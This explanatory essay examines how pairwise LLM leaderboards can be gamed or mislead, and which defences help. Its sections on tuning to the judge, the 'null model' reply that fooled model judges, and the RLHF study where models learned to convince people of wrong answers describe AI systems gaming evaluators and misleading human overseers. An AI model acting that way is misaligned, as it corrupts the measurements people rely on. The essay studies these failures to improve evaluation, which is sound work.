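In an open arena, luck affects a score less as visitors vote on new prompts. If a model's score is 23 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 fresh votes reduce the error to about 14 points on average, even if the old votes still count. LMArena responded to the criticism by promising that, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. The model's score is preliminary until it has collected enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify a number.

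On a fixed set, part of the luck never fades. Suppose the 15 points of noise have two independent sources. One is that a variant happens to suit these particular prompts better or worse than others like them, which contributes 12 points. The other is randomness in its answers and in the verdicts, which contributes 9 points (12² + 9² = 15²). On average, the winner's 23 points of luck divide in proportion to the squares:

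23 × 144/225 ≈ 15 points from the prompts

23 × 81/225 ≈ 8 points from the answers and verdicts

If the organiser generates new answers from the winning variant and has them judged, the 8 points disappear on average. Only changing the prompts can remove the other 15.

A public prompt set makes the problem of privately testing many variants worse. On Chatbot Arena, a private test needs thousands of votes from visitors, and the operators know how many variants each company has entered. Anyone can run Arena-Hard-Auto, so a developer can compare hundreds of variants on its own computers without telling anybody.

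Choosing the best variant isn't always gaming. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is reasonable when the variants differ in quality. But voters may prefer a variant for reasons that matter little to its users.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement, promoted one of them, Maverick, with a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. But the announcement attributed that score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

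Testers soon reported that Maverick did much better on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Maverick's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tested the released version, which was in 32nd place a week after the launch.

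The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole difference, since the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth with style control on. Its tone may also have appealed to voters, and style control didn't adjust for tone.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded to a different accusation by denying that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports these remarks and adds that LeCun had almost nothing to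 do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

Fixed prompts would not have prevented this, since Meta could have entered the same custom version in a fixed-prompt arena. An arena can address the problem directly by testing the model customers get, either downloading it or buying access under an ordinary account. Arena's current policy relies partly on developers' promises. A developer must confirm in writing that an early-release model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

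Fixed prompts make it quick to check later whether a released model is the same one the arena tested. The organiser can give the released model the same 500 prompts and have judges compare the new answers with the stored ones. If both sets come from the same model, each should win about half the time. A win rate outside roughly 46% to 54% would be hard to explain by chance.

### Unequal access to prompts

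A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the arena sends it. Singh and colleagues explain that if another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask for a 20% sample of the data involving its model. Developers also received different amounts of data because the site showed some models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

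The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Private variants also bring in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

LMArena objected that the true figure for open models was 40.9%. But the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

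A fixed-prompt arena removes this inequality because every model gets each prompt the same number of times. A developer who enters 27 variants sees no more prompts than a developer who enters one.

Fixed prompts also prevent a distortion that can occur when an arena retires models while its mix of prompts is changing. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the operators' code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts was changing too. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired early had hardly been tested in Russian. In the researchers' simulation with four models, the ranking changed when one model was retired before the mix of prompts shifted. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but only a fixed set of prompts would test newer models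 on the same questions.

### Training on the prompts

Equal access doesn't prevent gaming if every developer can see the whole test. A fixed set that stays the same repeats all of its prompts from month to month, so developers can prepare for every one. Even in an open arena, last month's prompts are useful preparation because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January, or 9% with close paraphrases included.

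The researchers measured how much a developer could gain by training on this kind of data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. The only difference was the share of the training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
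|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, equivalent to about 200 Elo points. Most of the gain came with the first 30%. The models didn't improve at all on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

LMArena objected that the experiment is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a static set with a model judge and no human votes. The objection is fair, but the static set makes the result more relevant to fixed-prompt arenas. Arena-Hard's prompts came from the site's visitors, so training on examples from the same site prepared a model well for the test. The researchers treated the 500 prompts as held out from training. A developer who trained on those exact prompts could presumably gain more.

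Some of the improvement may be real. Training a model on questions people ask may make it more useful to those people, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't show that. Comparing the three models on requests from a different group of users would have tested this. If the gain had disappeared there, it would have been specific to the arena.

### Tuning to the judge

Fixed prompts do not stop a developer from learning what the judge prefers. The risk is greatest when the judge is a known model, because a developer can run it on as many trial answers as the budget allows and train on the verdicts. Human panels are harder to query, but developers can still learn their general tastes from published comparisons.

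Remeli and Hardt found that model judges ranked contestants in much the same order as the contestants' accuracy did, and that correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the rankings. But when both answers were correct or both were wrong, as in most of the study's comparisons, the judge tended to prefer the one that repeated itself after giving its final answer.

The preference did little harm to the rankings, perhaps because none of the models had been trained to exploit it. A developer who trained a model to repeat itself could improve its results on many of those pairs without making it answer any more questions correctly. Results from models that weren't tuned to a judge therefore don't show how reliable the ranking would be if one of them were.

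#### A constant answer that beat real ones

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested an extreme case, a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Model judges gave it a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A model equal to the baseline would score 50 on the first two benchmarks.

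Secret prompts would not have prevented this, because the reply exploited the judge and worked even though the researchers assumed that the cheater had no access to the test questions. Adjusting for length didn't prevent it either, though a person would have rejected the reply at a glance.

Some arenas, including GDPval-AA, have since replaced the single judge with a panel, so a reply that fools only one member would win only some of the time. The panel could still fail if one reply fools all its members. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues still listed the gaming of model judges among the known weaknesses of comparison-based rankings.

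An organiser can catch the crudest version by checking whether a model has given nearly the same answer to different prompts. That may not be enough because, according to the 2024 study, a cheater could use a language model to write less conspicuous replies. It is better to have people read a random sample of each leading model's wins and check that the answers address the prompts. Reading even 30 wins per model would almost certainly expose a contestant whose success depended on irrelevant text.

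### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Works against | Doesn't work against | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts | Training on the prompts, unlimited private trials | Tuning to the judge, irrelevant replies that fool it | Outsiders can't inspect the prompts or repeat the test |
| Rotation | Training on old prompts, luck with particular prompts | Tuning to the judge | Small if the organiser publishes retired prompts |
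| Limits on submissions | Picking the luckiest of many variants | Trials on a developer's own computers | None, and publishing every result adds openness |
| Changing judges | Tuning to one judge | Tuning to preferences that all the judges share | Outsiders can't check the verdicts if the judge is secret |

When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it reported human comparisons on 1,800 prompts covering 12 kinds of use, including coding, asking for advice and summarising. It kept these prompts from its own modelling teams to prevent accidental overfitting, a precaution any company can easily copy. But Meta chose the prompts and ran the comparisons itself, so outsiders had to take its word for the result. Keeping the prompts secret within the company also did nothing to protect public leaderboards, as the Maverick episode showed a year later.

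To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an independent organiser has to send the prompts there. Keeping them secret then depends on the developer's promise not to store them or train on them. The organiser can run downloadable models on its own machines, so testing those models doesn't reveal the prompts to their developers.

Organisers who keep their prompts private can still recover some openness. They can publish a few examples, as AA-Briefcase does, let an outside reviewer read all the prompts, or publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file on the first day. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so when the organisers eventually release the prompts, anyone can recompute it and confirm that they are the originals.

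Rotating the prompts limits how long a developer can benefit from training on leaked ones. If an arena has 600 prompts and replaces 200 of them every three months, each prompt lasts nine months. In the earlier example, the 15 points of luck from particular prompts would shrink to about 10 after the first replacement, 5 after the second and zero after the third. The organiser can publish the retired prompts with all their answers and verdicts, so outsiders can check them a few months late.

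The main drawback of replacing the prompt set is the labour. Each time, someone has to find 200 good prompts, and with 20 models, that means generating 4,000 new answers and judging them. Models that their developers have withdrawn can't answer the new prompts, so they eventually drop out of the current ranking.

Singh and colleagues recommend strictly limiting how many private variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because a company could evade a per-model limit by calling its variants different models. Luck would still raise the best score among three equally good variants by an average of 13 points. Publishing all three scores lets readers see this, though some developers may stop submitting unfinished models if they can't keep poor results private.

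A cleaner method is to use two sets of prompts. Developers can test as many variants as they like on a practice set, then enter one in a single scored run on different prompts, so luck in the practice scores can't inflate the published score. This requires a second prompt set, and the scored prompts have to stay secret until the run is over.

Replacing the judge removes the benefit of tuning a model to the old judge's particular tastes, but ratings from before and after the change aren't comparable. In a fixed-prompt arena, the organiser can solve this by having the new judge reassess all the stored answers. If one model falls much further than the others in the new ranking, its developer may have tuned it to the old judge, or the two judges may just differ in taste. Having people compare a few dozen of that model's answers with its rivals' can help to tell which.

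## Factual errors that judges miss

An arena can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one even if nobody tries to game it. The judge only has to pick the better answer. If one answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, and the judge neither knows the date nor looks it up, the mistake doesn't affect the verdict. Even if the judge notices, they give only one verdict on the whole answer, so a clearer explanation or friendlier tone can outweigh the mistake.

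In an LMArena example given by Surge AI, the company behind Hemingway-bench, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly explained that they hold different amounts. The rectangle covers 117 square inches and the circle about 64, so a cook who trusted the winning answer could end up with nearly twice as much batter as the round pan holds.

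### How much unnoticed errors matter

Suppose model X makes a factual error on 10% of prompts and model Y on 20%, independently of each other. Judges who see no difference in correctness choose Y's answer 58% of the time because they prefer its style. Judges who notice an error in only one answer choose the other answer.

| What the answers contain | Share of prompts | X's win rate if judges notice no errors | X's win rate if judges notice every error |
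|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Only Y wrong | 18% | 42% | 100% |
| Only X wrong | 8% | 42% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 42% | 42% |
| All prompts | 100% | 42% | 49% |

If judges notice half of the errors, X wins about 46% of the time and trails by about 31 Elo points. It trails by about 56 points if they notice none of the errors and about 6 if they notice all of them.

So Y ranks first even if judges notice every error, although it makes twice as many errors as X. On 74% of prompts the two answers are equally correct or equally wrong, so style decides the comparison. With perfect fact-checking, X would rank first only if judges preferred Y's style less than about 57% of the time. Ranking Y first may be reasonable for film recommendations, but it would be a bad result for drug doses, and collecting more verdicts would only make it look more certain.

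Verdicts also don't record how serious an error is. Suppose that over 100 prompts, X makes 10 errors that each cost the user $10, and Y makes 20 that each cost $1,000. X's errors would cost $100 in total and Y's $20,000. If judges treat any error as a reason to choose the other answer, swapping the two costs per error wouldn't change the ranking.

### Evidence that judges overlook errors

The cake pan example comes from an audit of 500 LMArena votes by Surge AI, which disagreed with 52% of them. In another example, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Dorothy says it when she arrives in Oz, not when she first sees the Emerald City.

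The examples show that voters can miss a plain mistake, but the 52% figure is weak evidence about how often they do. Surge doesn't say how it chose the votes or who reviewed them, and it doesn't separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about taste. It also has a commercial interest in discrediting a free public vote. If every vote had picked a winner, a reviewer choosing at random would have disagreed with about half of them. The graduate students who looked up facts for Chiang and colleagues disagreed with Chatbot Arena's voters far less often.

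#### Planted errors

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, ran a more controlled test on model judges. They took a Llama 3 8B model's answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and changed one important fact in each, for example by turning "always" into "never". For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the original answers in other ways without changing the facts. GPT-4o-mini then judged each version against the usual baseline:

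| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A wrong fact hurt the model's results little more than dull wording did, although few users would prefer a false answer to a short one. The judge was a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably catch more errors. The 13% is also not a detection rate, because the judge could detect an error and still rate the answer above the baseline's.

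Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness along with an overall preference. Across the models, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence that style drives the overall scores than it seems, because judges tend to give an answer they like high scores on every criterion.

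They also compared how benchmarks rank models. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which both use questions with known answers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.89. The researchers then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, and found that judges' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests.

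But the preferences and the test scores came from different questions. A model that writes good code and knows little history could do well on Arena-Hard-Auto and badly on a knowledge test even if the judge made no mistakes. The planted errors are therefore better evidence of what judges miss.

#### Training for approval

People can miss errors even when they only have to judge correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. They tested it on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

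After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The participants assessed answers one at a time, so the study doesn't show how often such a model would win a comparison. But it suggests that the share of errors that judges notice can differ between models. If judges notice all of X's errors and none of Y's in the earlier example, X's win rate falls to about 38%, which is lower than if they noticed no errors at all.

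#### Questions the judge can't answer

A model judge can read far more text than a hurried person, but it can still miss factual errors if it lacks the relevant knowledge. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested model judges against answers that people had labelled for correctness. One of its finance questions asks for a comparison of three ways to report a stake in another company. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the study, the study's data include 1,200 labelled responses, and judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves.

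*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also suggests that models grade poorly when they lack knowledge of the subject. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When a model graded the exam answers, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. Legal writing is hard to grade for other reasons too, so missing knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

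Judges may also err in a consistent direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research, also from 2026, in which judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

### Evidence that rankings can still match accuracy

A judge can make many mistakes on individual pairs and still rank the models well. Suppose two models are right on 50% and 30% of questions, independently. Only the first is right on 35% of questions, and only the second on 15%. The judge recognises the correct answer in 60% of those cases and guesses at random on the rest. The first model's win rate is then

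0.35 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.50 × 50% = 52%

Over 500 questions, this small advantage puts the better model first about 81% of the time. But if the judge prefers the weaker model's style and chooses it 55% of the time when both answers are right or both are wrong, the better model's win rate drops to 49.5% and the order reverses.

Remeli and Hardt provide the strongest evidence that this works in practice. Their pairwise rankings nearly matched the accuracy rankings on four of five benchmarks, and unlike Feuer and colleagues, they measured preferences and accuracy on the same questions. To check whether their results depended on removing models with nearly equal accuracy, they put those models back on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This raised the number of models from 27 to 41, but the share of misordered pairs rose only from about 7.5% to 9%.

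SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, was much harder for the judges. The table shows the share of model pairs that each judge ranked in the wrong order. Random ordering would give 50%. Except for gpt-oss-20b, the figures are converted from the rank correlations that Remeli and Hardt published.

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Misordered when it compared answers | Misordered when it marked answers singly |
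|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 17% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b is impressive for a judge that could answer only one question in twenty. Of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 models, it misordered 11 when it compared answers and 21 when it marked them one at a time. But phi-4 could answer about as few questions, and it did only slightly better than chance when it compared answers. The one strong judge, o3, did better when it marked answers one at a time. An organiser therefore can't rely on comparisons to make up for a judge's inability to answer the questions.

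In single marking, phi-4 usually marked a reply as wrong when the model declined to answer, which penalised models that admitted not knowing. Gemma was a very poor fact-checker, accepting 91.3% of attempted answers as correct, but it ranked the models fairly well because the few answers it rejected came mostly from the least accurate ones.

#### The repetition experiment

Rankings based only on comparisons in which both answers were correct or both were wrong still misordered just 16% of model pairs. The judge must have been responding to something related to accuracy, and Remeli and Hardt identified one such feature. Some models kept going after giving a final answer, repeating it or the whole question.

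To test whether repetition affected verdicts, they took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems, none of which contained any. They then added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer and asked o3 to judge:

- With no repetition, the first answer won 65% of the time.
- With repetition added to the first answer, it won 29%.
- With repetition added to the second answer, the first won 81%.

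The judge clearly preferred answers without the repetition. A developer who trained a model to repeat itself would therefore lose comparisons, contrary to the earlier account of this experiment under "Tuning to the judge".

The judge's penalty for repetition improved the ranking because weaker models repeated themselves more. A very small Qwen model repeated itself in 97.8% of its answers, and GPT-4o in none. The judge could therefore favour the more accurate model without checking any facts. Penalising repetition is unlikely to help a judge compare today's leading models, which nearly always stop when they have finished. The judge would have to rely on other features, which may be unrelated to accuracy.

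When exactly one answer was correct, repetition seemed to matter much less. The gap between the last two conditions shrank from 52 percentage points to 7, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. This suggests the judge put correctness first when it could recognise it. But there were only 108 such pairs, and the interval extends to 21 points.

#### Where the result may not apply

Remeli and Hardt tested only questions with known, mostly short answers. A market report may contain forty claims, including one wrong figure, and have no single final answer to assess. They also instructed their judges to pick the answer more likely to be correct. In most arenas, judges pick the better answer, so style can affect the verdict more.

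The SimpleQA test also left out pairs in which a model declined to answer. This removed many comparisons, because Claude models declined between 36% and 62% of the questions. It also meant the test didn't measure whether judges prefer a confident made-up answer to an honest "I don't know". That choice matters a great deal to users, and an arena rewards guessing if its judges prefer the made-up answer.

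Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that they did not test models trained to win comparisons. The study by Wen and colleagues suggests that such training could weaken the link between approval and accuracy. So Remeli and Hardt's results are a good reason to trust comparisons of ordinary models on questions like theirs, but they don't show that an arena for long professional work ranks models by accuracy.

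### Giving the judge reference answers

The most direct remedy is to give the judge the correct answer. OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels* reports that human-written reference answers greatly improved judges' agreement with people and reduced self-preference.

Reference answers suit fixed prompts because each answer can be reused for every model and every later round. At 20 minutes per prompt, an expert would need about 167 hours to write references for 500 prompts. Experts can't write references in time for an open arena, where each prompt arrives minutes before the vote.

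A reference can also make the judge too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* found that judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. If the reference says that someone was born in Lyon, a judge may reject "France", which is less specific but still true. If a question asks for a film by a director and the reference names one, a judge may reject the director's other films. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't help, because they all have the same incomplete reference.

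For long answers, a list of facts that must be right is usually a better reference for judges than a complete sample answer. It leaves writers free to organise the material differently, and it can include known mistakes to watch for. But neither kind of reference will help a judge catch a false statement about something it doesn't mention. For a poem or a birthday message, there may be nothing to put in a reference.

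### Giving the judge sources and tools

A judge with a search engine could look up Dorothy's line, and a judge that can run code could recalculate a spreadsheet. The judges in GDPval-AA have the task's reference files, so they can compare a figure in a report with the spreadsheet it came from. An ordinary program is often enough to check numerical answers. AA-AnalystAgent, the set of data questions with answer keys, uses a numerical check that can override the model judge.

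Fixed prompts make thorough checking much less work. Twenty models answering 500 prompts produce 10,000 answers, but comparing every pair takes 95,000 comparisons. The organiser can have each answer checked once and attach the findings to every comparison that includes it. A mistake in the check then affects all 19 of that answer's comparisons, so any finding that would change a verdict is worth checking a second time.

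A judge with search tools can still miss factual errors. It may check the easy claims and skip the important one, or find a web page that repeats the mistake. Some claims, such as what a company's managers agreed last month, have no public source. Searching also takes time and money, so an organiser has to decide how many claims to check in each answer. Even when the judge finds an error, it has to weigh it against everything else in the two answers to reach a single verdict.

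### Reporting accuracy separately

An organiser can avoid that problem by publishing a factual score next to the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience for this purpose. The test originally had 6,000 questions across 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000. At launch, all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions falsely than correctly. Accuracy makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's main index, and avoiding false answers makes up another 5%.

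Counting wrong answers separately from declined questions can change which model looks better. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while another gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50. The first has higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer cancels a right one, it scores 0 and the second scores 40. Someone who checks every answer might still choose the first, but someone who acts on answers without checking them should choose the second.

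A general knowledge test can't show whether a model makes mistakes in the arena's own tasks, because a model may know plenty of facts and still copy the wrong column from a spreadsheet. To measure these mistakes, the organiser can have people check a random sample of the stored answers. With 200 answers per model, error rates of 10% and 20% would differ by 10 percentage points, give or take about 7. That sample is large enough to show which of the two models is more accurate, but not to separate models with closer error rates.

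#### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Using a model for these checks costs less, and the organiser can partly correct for its mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into the estimate: how often the judge accepts a correct answer and how often it accepts a wrong one. Suppose those rates are 90% and 30%, and the judge accepts 66% of a model's answers. The model's true accuracy is then

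(66% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 60%

The calculation overestimates a model's accuracy if its mistakes are unusually convincing. Suppose another model is also right 60% of the time, but the judge accepts 45% of its wrong answers. The judge then accepts 72% of the model's answers overall, and the same formula gives an accuracy of 70%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version that allows error rates to vary between groups of answers, but the organiser still has to know those rates.

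People therefore have to check some answers by hand. Statistical correction can reduce the number of hand-checked answers needed, but by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. This may well be the case for a new model at the top of a leaderboard.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, the Artificial Analysis arena for simulated office projects, scores facts and preferences separately and then combines the scores. According to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a rubric tests whether each submission followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Pairwise tests then compare the quality of the analysis and, separately, the presentation.

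The rubric reveals failures that comparisons alone would not. When the arena opened in June, Claude Fable 5 ranked first overall but met every rubric criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Much of the difficulty was in finding facts scattered through the project files. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the prompt, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

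A model can improve its presentation without getting more facts right. The two models that scored highest on presentation looked at images of their own files an average of 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Separate scores for correctness and presentation let readers see whether a model won because its work was correct or because it looked better.

Artificial Analysis calculates its headline rating by converting rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches and combining them with the two pairwise ratings, so good presentation can make up for missed facts. The rubric pass rate is a better guide for someone choosing a model for accuracy.

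Graders using the rubric can also miss factual errors, because they see the submission but never the source files it cites. Their instructions are to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail one because they can't open the source. A grader can catch a wrong revenue figure if the rubric lists the correct one, but would have no way to discover an invented quotation with a plausible file name and page number.

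### The hallucination gate in Harvey LAB-AA

Harvey LAB-AA addresses this kind of invention directly, and a pairwise arena could adopt its method, although it isn't one itself. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, supplies 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Models read case documents and write memos, contract revisions and similar work. Three model judges then assess the work against a rubric of 44 to 90 criteria.

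Artificial Analysis reports that the headline score in the first version was the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion. But when Harvey asked legal experts to choose between two otherwise thorough answers, hallucinations (invented or unsupported claims presented as fact) were one of the main reasons for their choice. Version 1.1 therefore gives a task a score of zero if the answer contains even one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on an important point.

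A model first lists claims that contradict the documents, cite content that isn't there, or have no basis in the record. A second judge then checks each finding against the same documents and can uphold it, dismiss it or change its severity. Only serious findings that remain after this step trigger the gate.

These results come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, with every model at its "max" setting:

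| Model | Rubric criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more rubric criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but ranked tenth. If its material hallucinations were spread randomly across the tasks, only about 19% of its submissions would have none. Scoring by the rubric alone would have ranked it first among these models, because a submission can meet every criterion and still contain false claims.

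The gate explains only part of the low scores. GPT-6 Astra has almost no material hallucinations but still scores 8.6%, because a judge fails a task if the model misses even one of dozens of criteria. An organiser can adopt the gate without this all-or-nothing rule.

The checker is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and all eight OpenAI entries in the top fifteen have fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task. The lowest figure for any other developer is 0.36. OpenAI's models may invent less, or GPT-6 Sol may overlook mistakes that resemble its own. Artificial Analysis compared several checkers before choosing this one, and found little self-preference in the three judges that apply the rubric. Rechecking a sample of submissions with another developer's model, and having lawyers settle the differences, would help show which explanation is right.

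The gate doesn't check legal correctness, including citations to statutes, case law and legal doctrine, so a memo that describes every document accurately could pass even if it relies on a case that doesn't exist. The rubric may catch some of these errors, but only where it has a relevant criterion. The gate also treats a submission with one material hallucination the same as one with ten.

A pairwise arena could use a similar rule, so that an answer with a confirmed serious error loses to an answer without one. Even if the rule caught every serious error, X would win only 49% of its comparisons with Y, because style would decide the comparisons that the rule didn't. The organiser would do better to publish the share of answers without a confirmed serious error, 90% for X and 80% for Y, next to the ranking.
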